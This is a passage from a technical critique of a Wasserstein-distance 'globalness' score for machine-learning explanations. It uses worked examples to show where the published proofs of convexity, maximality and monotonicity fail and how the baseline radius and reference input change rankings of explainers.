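The second and third rows are Hill and colleagues' example. The explanations in the second row are closer together, so that explainer should count as more global, but entropy and both divergences give the two rows the same score. Swapping the names (0, 1) and (1, 1) turns the second row into the third. For selections, a one-to-one renaming like this never changes entropy, or a divergence from a uniform baseline, because the same probabilities remain in the sum, so these candidates fail the second half of P6.

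Permuting features preserves distance, so Hill and colleagues describe the failure loosely when they write in their main text that the candidates are invariant to "feature permutation, which is a non-isometric transformation". For example, swapping income and debt turns the lender's gradients (2, −1) and (2, 0) into (−1, 2) and (0, 2), which are still 1 apart. The proof in their appendix is about permuting the explanations themselves, as in the renaming above, and it is sound for a finite set of explanations.

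### Where the candidates fail for attributions

The argument doesn't carry over directly to attributions, because the continuous version of entropy uses a density in place of probabilities and changes when a map stretches the space. For example, doubling every attribution over s features adds s bits to the entropy. P6 requires only one map that changes the score, so continuous entropy satisfies P6 as written. Divergences from a fixed ball also change when the attributions shrink or grow.

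The underlying fault remains, though, because moving two separate clumps of explanations closer together without changing their shapes doesn't change the entropy. It also doesn't change the divergence from a uniform baseline, as long as the clumps stay inside the ball.

A more practical problem is that a finite dataset gives finitely many attributions, while the default baseline is spread continuously over a ball, so the two distributions share no mass. Total variation is then 1 and KL divergence is infinite, for every explainer and every dataset. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which two distributions that each sit on a single point have a total variation of 1 unless the points coincide, whereas their Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points. The candidates therefore also fail P2. As a sample from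 the baseline grows, it converges weakly to the baseline, but its total variation from the baseline stays at 1 instead of falling to 0. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) makes the same general point about total variation and KL divergence.

Hill and colleagues compare the candidates on artificial single-feature explanations. Half cluster around −12 and half around 3, and the baseline is uniform from −30 to 30. They reported the values below.

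| Change to the explanations | Wasserstein Globalness | Entropy | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.4 | 0.71 |
| Reflection (x becomes −x) | 0.43 | 2.09 | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Shift (x becomes x + 12) | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.5 | 0.71 |
| Absolute value of x | 0.60 | 2.09 | Undefined | 0.71 |

Taking the absolute value reduces the distance between the cluster centres from 15 to 9. Wasserstein Globalness rises, as it should, while entropy and total variation stay the same.

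The KL column can't be right. Applying one smooth, invertible map to both distributions leaves any f-divergence unchanged, and reflecting this baseline gives the same baseline back, so reflection cannot lower the exact divergence from 29.4 to 10.0. Hill and colleagues print the KL formula with the two distributions in reverse order. That explains the undefined entry, since after the last change there are no explanations below zero, where the baseline still has mass, but it doesn't explain the effect of reflection. They estimated the values by random sampling, which is probably where the error arose. A direct calculation in the usual order, ignoring the negligible tails beyond ±30, gives a KL divergence of 2.01 and a total variation of 0.80 in all four rows. KL divergence therefore doesn't change when the clusters move closer together, which is the same fault the other two candidates have.

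### Axioms for diversity in general

Globalness is the opposite of diversity, and researchers have proposed axioms for diversity too. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, consider a fixed number of items and the distances between them, and require three things:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances increase and none decrease, diversity rises.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing an item that has no duplicate with a copy of another item lowers diversity.
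- **Continuity:** diversity varies continuously with the distances.

They checked 14 existing measures and found none with all three properties. For instance, the average distance between items lacks uniqueness, and the Vendi Score, a popular measure based on similarities, lacks both uniqueness and monotonicity. They constructed two measures that have all three properties, but both are NP-hard to compute, which in practice limits their use to small sets.

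Continuity resembles P2, but uniqueness is incompatible with P2. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that under uniqueness and continuity, diversity cannot depend on which items have the duplicates. If 999 applicants get (2, −1) and one gets (2, 0), the explanations must be exactly as diverse as if 500 applicants got each. As the number of applicants grows while only one gets (2, 0), the distribution converges to a constant explanation, so P2 requires its score to approach that of a constant explanation. But for every number of applicants, the score must equal that of an even split, and uniqueness requires an even split to be more diverse than a constant explanation. No score that depends only on the explanation distribution can satisfy both uniqueness and P2 for datasets of every size.

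A measure from Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, shows what uniqueness would mean for explanations. It satisfies all three axioms for points in Euclidean space, which is where attributions lie, and one can approximate it efficiently in any number of dimensions. (Whether an efficient measure exists for arbitrary distances is still an open problem.) The measure places a bump of volume 1 over each point and takes the total volume that the bumps cover, counting overlaps once. For two points a distance r apart, this comes to

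1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets how far apart two points must be to count as clearly distinct. With σ = 1, the lender's two gradient explanations count as 1.45 explanations. They would still count as 1.45 if only one applicant in a million got the second one. That may suit someone who wants to know how much of a space a collection covers. For globalness it is the wrong answer, since an explainer with one exception in a million is very nearly global, and Hill and colleagues were right not to require uniqueness.

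### The missing property

Monotonicity would require the globalness score to fall when explanations move further apart and none move closer together. It belongs to the idea of spread, but it is not among the six properties. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) lists it among the properties that Solow and Polasky discussed for their measure of biodiversity.

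A score can have all six properties and still rank explainers in the wrong order. The three-number score above gives 0.5 to an explainer that returns (0, 0) for half the inputs and (0, 1) for the rest. If the second explanation changes to (1, 1), the distance between the two explanations doubles, and the score rises to 1 when it should fall.

Simply adding monotonicity to the list doesn't work for attributions. Doubling every explanation in the baseline distribution doubles all the distances, so the score would have to fall below the baseline's. But the baseline already scores zero, the lowest score P1 allows. Selections don't have this problem at the baseline, because the uniform distribution has the largest possible average distance.

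One solution for attributions is to give up P4. Let D be the average Euclidean distance between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs, and let the score be 1/(1 + D). For explanations in a bounded region, this score has the other five properties and monotonicity, and only constant explanations reach its maximum of 1. The lender's gradient scores 0.67. However, no explainer scores zero, and the score depends on the units of the attributions, so it would change if the lender measured its own scores on a scale of 100 instead of 10.

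## Wasserstein Globalness defined and tested against the requirements

Entropy and the f-divergences don't account for how far apart two explanations are, so Hill and colleagues base their score on the Wasserstein distance, which does. They present a theorem that the score has all six properties. The theorem needs only a small correction for feature selections, but for attributions it is wrong in ways that can change which explainer scores as more global.

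### The Wasserstein distance

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a heap of earth into a new shape with the least work. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes the theory that grew from this problem as a way to compare distributions "by asking how mass should move".

A distribution of explanations can be treated like a pile of earth to be moved. Suppose one explainer gives debt a score of −1 for half the applicants and 0 for the other half, while a second gives 0 for half and 1 for the other half. To turn the first distribution into the second, we could move every score up by 1, or we could leave the scores at 0 and move those at −1 to 1, a distance of 2. Each of these is a transport plan, which states how much mass goes from each starting point to each end point.

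The cost of a plan is the average distance moved, with each distance first raised to a power p. If p = 1, both plans cost 1. If p = 2, the first still costs 1 but the second costs 2, because squaring penalises long moves. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan, with a p-th root at the end to return to the original units:

W_p(P, Q) = (min over π of E[d(x, y)^p])^(1/p)

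Here π is a plan, x is where a piece of mass starts, y is where it ends and d is the distance between them. Mathematicians often call π a coupling, as *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (2021) does. The distance between the two explainers is 1 for either value of p.

If the second explainer gave 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, total variation would stay at 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance of order 1 would rise from 1 to 50.5.

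### From a distance to a score

Hill and colleagues turn this distance into a score in three steps:

1. Centre the attributions by subtracting their average. Selections skip this step.
2. Find the Wasserstein distance from the result to the baseline distribution U.
3. Divide by the same distance for a constant explanation.

In symbols, with μ the explanation distribution and δ a constant explanation,

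G_p(μ) = W_p(centred μ, U)

normalised score = G_p(μ) / G_p(δ)

By default, d is Euclidean distance for attributions and Hamming distance for selections, and U is uniform over a ball of radius k or over all possible selections. Hill and colleagues set p = 2 in their experiments.

Centring moves every constant attribution to the origin, so the divisor in step 3 is the same for every constant. For attributions over s features with p = 2, the divisor is k√(s/(s + 2)). For selections with p = 1, it is s/2, because a random selection differs from any fixed selection on half the features on average.

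The lender's gradient is (2, −1) for half the applicants and (2, 0) for the rest. After centring, these become (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). The default k is the length, before centring, of the longest attribution being compared. If the lender is comparing the gradient with Integrated Gradients, k is √5, or about 2.24.

The baseline is then uniform over a disc of that radius, and the best plan sends the upper half of the disc to the upper explanation and the lower half to the lower one. For two explanations at a distance a on either side of the centre, the average squared distance moved is

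W₂² = k²/2 + a² − 8ak/(3π)

The first term is the average squared distance of the disc's points from its centre. The last term is 2a times 4k/(3π), the average distance of those points from the line that halves the disc. With a = 0.5, W₂ is 1.34. The distance for a constant explanation is k/√2, or 1.58, so the gradient's normalised score is 0.85.

### Two opposite explanations

With one feature the formulas are simpler, and they show a problem. Let the baseline be uniform from −k to k, and let an explainer give half the inputs an attribution of a and the other half −a. The average is already zero, so centring changes nothing. The best plan matches the right half of the baseline with a and the left half with −a. By symmetry we can look at the right half alone:

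W₂² = (1/k) ∫₀ᵏ (x − a)² dx = k²/3 − ak + a²

A constant explanation has a = 0 and so a squared distance of k²/3. Dividing by this and writing r for a/k gives

normalised score = √(1 − 3r + 3r²)

*Non-negativity and zero isolation for generalized mixtures of densities* (2023) restates a theorem that gives a simple check on the result for p = 1. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. That area is ((k − a)² + a²)/(2k), and dividing it by k/2 gives a normalised score of 1 − 2r + 2r².

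The table compares this explainer with one whose attributions are spread evenly from −a to a. The second explainer has a normalised score of 1 − r for both values of p.

| r = a/k | Two explanations, p = 1 | Two explanations, p = 2 | Even spread from −a to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

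The evenly spread explainer's score falls steadily as its attributions spread out, as it should. The score for two explanations falls until they are k apart, then climbs back to 1. At r = 1, the explainer gives half the users the largest positive attribution under comparison and the other half an equally large negative one, yet it gets the same score as an explainer that gives everyone the same attribution.

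Wasserstein Globalness measures how far the explanations are from an even spread. The score is therefore high when they crowd together in the middle, but also when they crowd at the edges and leave the middle empty. Only the first case fits the usual meaning of "global".

So the score violates monotonicity, the requirement that it fall when explanations move further apart. The earlier argument that monotonicity conflicts with the six listed requirements relied on explanations outside the baseline's ball, but here all the explanations stay inside it.

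An uneven split doesn't help. If a share q of the inputs gets one explanation, the rest get another, and the two are a distance D apart, then for p = 2

(normalised score)² = 1 − 3q(1 − q)(D/k)(2 − D/k)

At D = 2k the right-hand side is 1 for every q. For any given split the score is lowest at D = k.

Hill and colleagues' single-feature test, described above, couldn't have revealed this. They moved two clusters from 15 apart to 9 apart with a stated k of 30, so both distances were in the range where the score works. Their results also don't match that k, since direct calculation gives 0.61 before the move and 0.75 after it, but they report 0.43 and 0.60. A k of about 18.6 reproduces both reported values. That is roughly the largest attribution expected in a sample from these clusters, so they probably used the default radius instead of the stated one.

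### A wrong ranking for the lender

The turn in the curve also matters for ordinary explainers. For the lender's four applicants, Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1), (2, 0), (−2, −1) and (−2, 0). After centring, these points are the corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±0.5), and the best plan assigns each a quarter of the disc. With k = √5, the distance from the baseline is 1.42 and the normalised score is 0.90.

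The gradient scored 0.85. Integrated Gradients is more global by this measure, although it has four explanations that are up to 4.1 apart, while the gradient has two that are only 1 apart. Integrated Gradients scores higher because its explanations are near the edge of the disc.

A larger k would put the two methods in the expected order. So would the sliced Wasserstein distance, the approximation that Hill and colleagues use in practice. With the same k, it gives the gradient 0.79 and Integrated Gradients 0.69. The error therefore comes from the score as defined and may not appear in their experiments. But the approximation still lacks monotonicity. As two opposite explanations over two features approach the edge, the sliced score falls to 0.65 and then rises to 0.92.

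### What the published proof gets right

The table gives the result of checking each property, with explanations restricted to the baseline's ball.

| Property | Selections | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 Non-negativity | Holds | Holds |
| P2 Continuity | Holds | Holds |
| P3 Convexity | Holds for p = 1 only | Fails |
| P4 Fully local | Holds | Holds |
| P5 Fully global | Holds | Fails with two or more features |
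| P6 Selective invariance | Holds | Holds if k stays fixed |
| Monotonicity (not on the list) | Fails | Fails |

P1 and P4 are immediate. A distance is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions.

For P2, Hill and colleagues use the triangle inequality. If μₙ is close to μ, the distances from the two to the baseline can differ by at most the distance between them:

|W_p(μₙ, U) − W_p(μ, U)| ≤ W_p(μₙ, μ)

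If all the explanations stay in a bounded region, as Hill and colleagues assume, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as μₙ converges weakly to μ. This still holds after centring, because the averages also converge when the region is bounded.

The first half of P6 holds because centring cancels any shift, and rotating or reflecting a ball leaves it unchanged. The qualification about k is needed because the default radius depends on the attributions before centring. Adding 10 to every attribution increases the default k and changes the score, even though the explanations stay in the same positions relative to each other.

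The second half of P6 requires only that some one-to-one map changes the score. For attributions, halving them all is usually enough. For selections over two features, an example is an explainer that returns (0, 0) for half the inputs, (1, 0) for a quarter and (1, 1) for a quarter. To reach the baseline, a quarter of the mass has to move from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1, so the score for p = 1 is 0.25. If we rename (1, 1) as (0, 1), that quarter has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) instead, a distance of 2, and the score doubles to 0.5. The score should rise here, because the renaming reduces the average distance between explanations from 0.875 to 0.75.

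### The convexity step

The proof of P3, the rule about mixtures, starts well. Take the best plan for moving P to the baseline and the best plan for moving Q there, and mix the two plans in the same proportions as P and Q. The result is a valid plan for the mixture, though perhaps not the cheapest one. If the two plans cost A and B, the mixture's score is therefore at most

(λA + (1 − λ)B)^(1/p)

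Hill and colleagues then set this equal to λA^(1/p) + (1 − λ)B^(1/p), which moves the root inside the sum. The two are equal for p = 1, but for any larger p the first is bigger unless A = B or λ is 0 or 1, so the bound doesn't prove convexity.

A single selected feature is enough for a counterexample. The possible selections are 0 and 1, and the baseline assigns each to half the inputs. Let p = 2.

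- An explainer that always returns 0 must move half its mass a distance of 1. The average squared distance is 0.5, and the score before normalising is √0.5, or 0.707.
- The baseline itself scores 0.
- An equal mixture of the two returns 0 for three quarters of the inputs. It must move a quarter of its mass, so the score is √0.25, or 0.5.

The first two scores average 0.354, and the mixture scores 0.5. Normalising rescales these to 0.5 and 0.707, which does not change the conclusion. Hill and colleagues use order p = 2 throughout their experiments, so the theorem fails in the setting where they rely on it.

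Leaving out the root restores convexity. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves that the p-th power of the Wasserstein distance is convex, using the same mixture of plans but without taking the root. *Mean field, hydrodynamic and graph limits for deterministic interacting particle systems* (2022) gives the same short proof and traces the result to a theorem in Cédric Villani's textbook on optimal transport. In the example, the squared scores are 0.5 and 0 for the two components and 0.25 for the mixture, which is exactly their average.

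With the root left in, a weaker inequality still holds. The distance between two mixtures is at most the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances between their parts. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) call this mixture p-convexity in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*. In the example, the upper limit is 0.5, and the mixture's distance equals it.

Taking the p-th power doesn't change which of two explainers ranks as more global, but the error matters to someone who averages scores over groups of applicants and expects the pooled score to be no higher than that average.

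### Centring and the maximum

The convexity proof has a second gap for attributions, which remains even when p = 1. The two plans start from the centred versions of P and Q, so mixing them gives a plan for the mixture of the two centred distributions. But the score of the pooled inputs depends on the mixture centred as a whole, which is a different distribution unless P and Q have the same average.

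Suppose there are two features. P is the constant explanation (k, 0) and Q is the constant explanation (−k, 0). Centring moves each of them to the origin, so each has a normalised score of 1. Their equal mixture has an average of zero, so centring leaves its two explanations at opposite ends of the disc. Setting a = k in the formula for the disc gives

(normalised score)² = 1 + 2 − 16/(3π) ≈ 1.30

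The mixture's score is 1.14. For p = 1, a similar calculation gives an average distance of 0.75k, against 0.667k for a constant explanation, and a normalised score of 1.125. So convexity fails for both orders, even though every explanation is inside the ball. Restricting explanations to the ball removes the contradiction in the list of properties, but this score still doesn't satisfy them all.

The same example violates P5, which requires that no explainer scores higher than a constant one. Hill and colleagues derive P5 from convexity by treating an explanation distribution as a mixture of constant explanations. They then look for the constant explanation with the greatest average distance from the baseline. This would be at the edge of the ball if explanations were not centred, but centring moves every constant explanation to the origin, which has the smallest average distance from the baseline.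 Their proof does not account for centring, and the statement that normalised scores lie between 0 and 1 is wrong for attributions.

This case can arise with an ordinary explainer. For the earlier model f = x₁ × x₂, Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for half the inputs and (−0.5, −0.5) for the rest. If we score Integrated Gradients by itself, the default k is the length of these two vectors, so they lie at opposite ends of the disc. The normalised score is then 1.14, which would make the explainer count as more global than one that never varies.

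With a single feature, constant explanations have the highest score, although others can tie with them. For a given average explanation, the p-th power of the score is convex, so an explainer with at most two distinct explanations has the highest score. Two explanations inside the interval can be at most 2k apart, and an explainer that gives two explanations at that distance ties with a constant one.

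The failure gets worse as the number of features grows. For p = 2, two equally common explanations at opposite ends of the ball have these scores:

| Features | Score at opposite ends of the ball | A pair outscores a constant explanation when a/k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

The limit as the number of features grows is √2, or about 1.41. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the mass lies close to the surface and almost at right angles to any given line through the centre, so moving two explanations outward along one line brings them very little closer to most of the mass.

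### Selections and the two-feature example

None of this affects selections, because they aren't centred. By symmetry, every constant selection has the same score. The p-th power of the score is convex, so no mixture of constant selections can score higher. P5 therefore holds for every p.

It holds even in the strict form, where only constant explanations reach the top score. Suppose an explainer returns two different selections, x and y. If we scale the two flows to match, mixing the best plans for "always x" and "always y" sends some mass from x to y and an equal amount from y to x. Leaving that mass in place would require less transport, so the mixture must score lower than a constant selection.

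The score does less well on the example that Hill and colleagues used against entropy and the f-divergences. One explainer returns (0, 0) and (0, 1), each for half the inputs, and another returns (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first should count as more global, because its explanations are closer together.

Wasserstein Globalness doesn't distinguish the two cases either. In each case, the explainer returns two of the four selections, while the baseline requires a quarter of the mass on each of the four. Half of the mass can stay where it is, and the other half must move one step to the two missing selections, so the average distance is 0.5. A constant selection has an average distance of 1, so both normalised scores are 0.5 for p = 1. For p = 2, both are 0.58.

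The tie depends on the even split. If 60 per cent of the inputs get (0, 0) and 40 per cent get the other selection, the scores for p = 1 are 0.6 for the closer pair and 0.5 for the more distant one, which is the right order. But even splits also produce ties when there are more features. For p = 1, two equally common selections at a distance of 3 tie with two at a distance of 4, those at 5 tie with those at 6, and so on.

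So monotonicity also fails for selections, though more mildly than for attributions. In these examples, increasing the distance leaves the score unchanged.

### Possible repairs

Hill and colleagues last revised their preprint on 12 March 2025, according to its version history as of August 2025. The paper's proceedings page showed no correction as of June 2026, so anyone who uses the score has to make the repairs themselves.

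For selections, using the p-th power of the score makes the theorem true. The new score still satisfies P1, P2, P4, P5 and P6, because taking the power preserves order and continuity, and it also satisfies P3. Setting p = 1 has the same effect. Neither change breaks the tie in the two-feature example.

For attributions, a restricted form of P3 holds. If P and Q have the same average explanation, centring their mixture is the same as mixing the centred distributions, and the p-th power of the score is convex. This is the weaker version of P3 suggested earlier to avoid the contradiction between P1, P3 and P4. It applies to two groups of applicants whose explanations have the same average and different spreads, but not to the lender's two branches, whose average explanations are (2, −1) and (2, 0).

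P5 is harder to fix. Dropping the centring would make the p-th power convex without restriction, but constant explanations would no longer all get the same score. With one feature and p = 2, an explainer that always returns k would score twice as high as one that always returns 0. Adding the same number to every attribution would also change the score, so P6 would fail.

Another option is to increase the baseline radius k, which moves the explanations away from the edge of the ball, where the score goes wrong. The second column of thresholds in the table above shows how large k must be for a pair of opposite explanations: about 1.2 times a with two features, and more than 6 times a with a hundred. Even then, a pair may be past the point where its score starts to rise, which is at half the threshold.

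The simplest safeguard is to compute the average distance between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs alongside the score. For the lender, this distance is 0.5 for the gradient and 2.3 for Integrated Gradients, so a user could see from these distances that the scores of 0.85 and 0.90 rank the two methods the wrong way round.

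## How the choice of baseline changes the score

The lender's gradient scored 0.85 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.90 against a baseline distribution spread over a disc of radius 2.24. With a radius of 4, they would score 0.91 and 0.69. The model and the explanations are the same in both cases, so changing the radius alone reverses which method counts as more global.

### Setting the radius

Attributions have no upper limit, so the baseline has to be confined to a ball. Hill and colleagues want that ball to hold every explanation under comparison, so they set its default radius k to the length of the longest attribution, which they find by running all the explainers on a sample of inputs.

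This rule doesn't guarantee that the explanations fit, because centring can move them outside the ball. Suppose nine applicants in ten get an attribution of 1 and the tenth gets −1. The longest attribution has length 1, so k is 1. But the average is 0.8, and subtracting it moves the tenth applicant's attribution to −1.8. Doubling the default k would always be enough, since no attribution can be more than 2k from the average.

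With one feature and p = 2, a single formula gives the score of any explainer:

(normalised score)² = 1 − 3D/k + 3V/k²

Here D is the average distance between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs, and V is the variance of the explanations. In one dimension, the optimal transport plan preserves order, so it matches the lowest explanations with the left end of the baseline and the highest with the right end. The average squared distance moved is then k²/3 − kD + V. Dividing this by k²/3, its value for a constant explanation, gives the formula.

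When explanations spread out, the D term lowers the score, as a globalness score should, but the V term raises it. Since the V term is divided by k², it matters most when k is small and fades fastest as k grows. When k is large, the score therefore ranks explainers by D alone, which gives the right order.

Both terms approach 0 as k grows, so every score tends to 1. This is true for any number of features, because the amount needed to collapse all the explanations to their average is fixed, while the divisor grows in proportion to k. A very large k puts the scores in the right order but makes the differences between them too small to be of much use.

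### Size and units

Shrinking an explainer's attributions has the same effect as enlarging the ball. An explainer whose attributions are spread evenly from −1 to 1 scores 0 at k = 1. If we divide all its attributions by 100 and keep k at 1, it scores 0.99, although the pattern of its explanations hasn't changed.

If every explainer's attributions shrink by the same factor, the default k shrinks with them and the scores stay the same. The problem arises when only some explainers' attributions shrink. Suppose the lender measures income and debt in units a tenth of the size. The gradient is a rate per unit, so its explanations become (0.2, −0.1) and (0.2, 0). Integrated Gradients measures contributions to the output, so its explanations don't change and k remains 2.24. The gradient's score rises from 0.85 to 0.98, which is now higher than Integrated Gradients' score of 0.90.

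Hill and colleagues remove this ambiguity by scaling every feature of their real datasets to a standard deviation of 1 before training. However, attributions from different methods are still in different units, and the paper's procedure doesn't convert them to a common scale.

### A ranking that reverses

Consider two explainers for a model with one feature. Explainer A gives half the inputs an attribution of 0.9 and the other half −0.9. Explainer B gives 0.5 and −0.5. B's explanations are closer together, so B should count as more global.

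| Radius k | A (±0.9) | B (±0.5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.51 | A |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | B |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.993 | B |

If someone compares only A and B, the default radius is 0.9, and A ranks first with the same score as a constant explanation. If they add a third explainer that gives every input the same attribution of 2, the default radius rises to 2, and B ranks above A. The order changes only because the third explainer's attributions are large, since A and B vary as much as they did before.

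Adding SAGE to the comparison would also change the lender's scores. SAGE's single explanation, (4, 0.25), has length 4.01, which raises k from 2.24 to 4.01. The gradient then scores 0.91 and Integrated Gradients 0.69, which is the right order, but only by luck. If the lender divided all its credit scores by 10, the gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations would shrink tenfold, while SAGE's would shrink a hundredfold because SAGE measures squared error. SAGE would then no longer determine k, and the order would be wrong again.

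### Why the published test found no reversal

Hill and colleagues tested several radii and found that the rankings stayed the same. In one test, they drew artificial explanations over two features from a Gaussian distribution centred on (0.2, 0.4) and truncated to the unit square, then widened the distribution step by step. The recommended radius was 0.66. In the other test, they used the Divorce dataset, in which 170 people answered 54 questions about their relationships. They made SmoothGrad's explanations more varied by reducing its noise level, and scored them with radii of 0.83, 1 and 2.

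This result is compatible with the reversal because the explanations had a different shape. If two explainers with one feature give explanations that have the same shape and average zero but differ in size, the formula above puts them in the wrong order when k is below a threshold. In the table, a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the two sets of explanations.

| Shape | Order is wrong when k is below | Default k | Order at the default k |
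|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite values, ±a | a₁ + a₂ | The larger of a₁ and a₂ | Always wrong |
| Even spread from −a to a | (a₁ + a₂)/2 | The larger of a₁ and a₂ | Always right |
| Gaussian with standard deviation a | 0.89(a₁ + a₂) | About 3 times the larger, for a few hundred inputs | Right in practice |

A Gaussian has most of its mass in the middle, but the few distant values in its tails set the default radius. The ball is therefore much wider than the region containing most of the explanations, and the score works well. A distribution of two opposite values has no tails, so its default ball is too small.

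For a Gaussian over two features, the score rises again only once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.49k, or 0.32 at the recommended radius. Truncating the distribution to the unit square keeps its standard deviation below 0.29 for each feature, so the first test never reached the range where a reversal could occur. The Divorce test varied the smoothing of one method and didn't compare methods with different units. Neither test therefore rules out a reversal between methods such as Integrated Gradients and SAGE, which the score is meant to compare.

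### Ranking the features instead

Hill and colleagues describe a variant that avoids choosing a radius by keeping only the order of the features. It replaces each attribution with a ranking and compares rankings by their Kendall tau distance, the number of feature pairs that the two rankings order differently. The baseline is uniform over the finite set of possible rankings.

Multiplying all of an explainer's attributions by a positive number doesn't change its rankings, so neither the output's units nor the presence of another explainer affects the score. The features' units can still affect the rankings when the attributions are gradients. If the lender measured debt in units ten times larger, the gradient for applicant A would be (2, −10), and debt's component would become larger than income's in absolute value.

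The score also depends on whether features are ranked by the signed value or the absolute size of their attributions. With signed values, Integrated Gradients ranks income first for applicants A and B and debt first for C and D, because a debt attribution of −1 or 0 is higher than an income attribution of −2. The two possible rankings are equally common, so the score is 0. With absolute values, income ranks first for every applicant and the score is 1. Hill and colleagues' gradient saliency already uses absolute values, so a fair comparison should use them for every method.

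The larger drawback of rankings is that features with almost no importance count as much as the others. Suppose a model has s features, and an explainer always gives the first an attribution of 1 and the rest tiny random values. Its explanations are nearly identical, and the usual score would be close to 1. But the rankings put the unimportant features in a random order each time. For p = 1, turning these rankings into the baseline only means moving the first feature to a random position, which takes (s − 1)/2 swaps on average. A constant ranking is s(s − 1)/4 swaps from the baseline on average, so the normalised score is 2/s. With 54 features, as in the Divorce data, that is 0.04. Rankings are therefore a better choice for a handful of features that all matter than for images with thousands of pixels.

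### Rescaling and other baselines

Another option is to put the explanations on a common scale before scoring them. For comparing variants of SHAP, *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing an explanation's attributions by the sum of their absolute values or by their standard deviation. Dividing each explanation by its length as a vector similarly keeps only its direction.

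With the default baseline, unit-length explanations all lie on the surface of the ball before centring, so opposite explanations can still outscore a constant one. A better baseline is uniform over the surface alone, with no centring. All constant explanations then get the same score, because any one of them can be rotated into any other. Without centring, the convexity argument for selections also applies here. When two explanations are equally common, the score falls as the angle between them grows, and is lowest when they point in opposite directions. For the lender, the gradient correctly scores higher (0.92) than Integrated Gradients (0.50).

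The drawback is that the score ignores how strong the attributions are. An input with attributions of (0.002, −0.001) counts the same as one with (2, −1), so noise in weak explanations can make an explainer's output look varied. An explanation of all zeros has no direction and needs a separate rule.

A third option is to choose k in advance and report it with the score. Adding an explainer to the comparison then can't change the order of the others, and readers can compare scores across papers that use the same model, data and k. A fixed k doesn't correct for differences in units, so it suits comparisons within one family of methods, such as SmoothGrad at several noise levels. No single k is correct, so it makes sense to report scores for several values and to distrust a ranking that changes with k.

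Hill and colleagues also list baselines for attributions that are never negative and for attributions between 0 and 1. These baselines need a different centring step. For example, with one feature and a baseline uniform from 0 to 1, an explainer whose attributions match the baseline exactly should score 0. If we first shift its attributions to an average of zero, they run from −0.5 to 0.5, and the explainer scores 0.87 instead.

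Even selections, which need no radius, sometimes need a different baseline, because many explainers always pick the same number of features. If an explainer always selects two features out of ten and returns every possible pair equally often, its explanations are as varied as they can be. Yet it scores 0.60 for p = 1, because the default baseline includes selections of every size, most of them with about five features. A baseline uniform over the 45 possible pairs would give it a score of 0.

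### The reference input

Many papers instead use "baseline" to mean the reference input against which a method such as Integrated Gradients measures contributions. The choice of reference input changes the explanations themselves, before they are scored. Sarpong and Commey list the usual options: a vector of zeros, the average input, inputs drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They ask researchers to report which one they used.

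For some models, the choice of baseline doesn't affect how much the explanations vary between inputs. In the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂, Integrated Gradients gives feature i an attribution equal to its weight times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, where x′ is the baseline. Changing the baseline shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input, and centring the attributions removes that shift. The same is true of any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, including the lender's.

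With the default radius, the choice of reference still affects the score, because the radius depends on the attributions before centring. Suppose both features are −1 or 1 and all four inputs are equally common. With a reference of (0, 0), the longest attribution has length 2.24 and the score is 0.85. With a reference of (1, 1), the attributions have the same pattern, but the longest is (−4, −2), with length 4.47, and the score falls to 0.60. With a fixed k, the two scores would be equal.

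When features interact, the reference changes the pattern as well. Take f = x₁ × x₂ on the same four inputs:

| Input | Output | Attribution from (0, 0) | Attribution from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−2, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) increases the number of distinct explanations from two to three, and the average distance between the explanations of two random inputs from 0.71 to 1.35. With k = 2 for both baselines, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.69. Both sets of attributions are correct, since the attributions for each input add up to the difference between the model's outputs at that input and at the baseline. So when features interact, the globalness of Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline as well as on the model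 and the data.

Hill and colleagues used a vector of zeros, the average of their standardised training data, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They used the same baseline for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, to save computation. Their comparisons are therefore consistent, but they don't show how the methods would score with other baselines or cover the more common form of SHAP, which compares each input with many others.

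### When distant data change a local explanation

To find the effect of knowing only an applicant's income, SHAP combines that income with the debts of other people in the dataset and averages the model's outputs for these combinations. The applicant's explanation can therefore depend on how the model treats people very unlike them.

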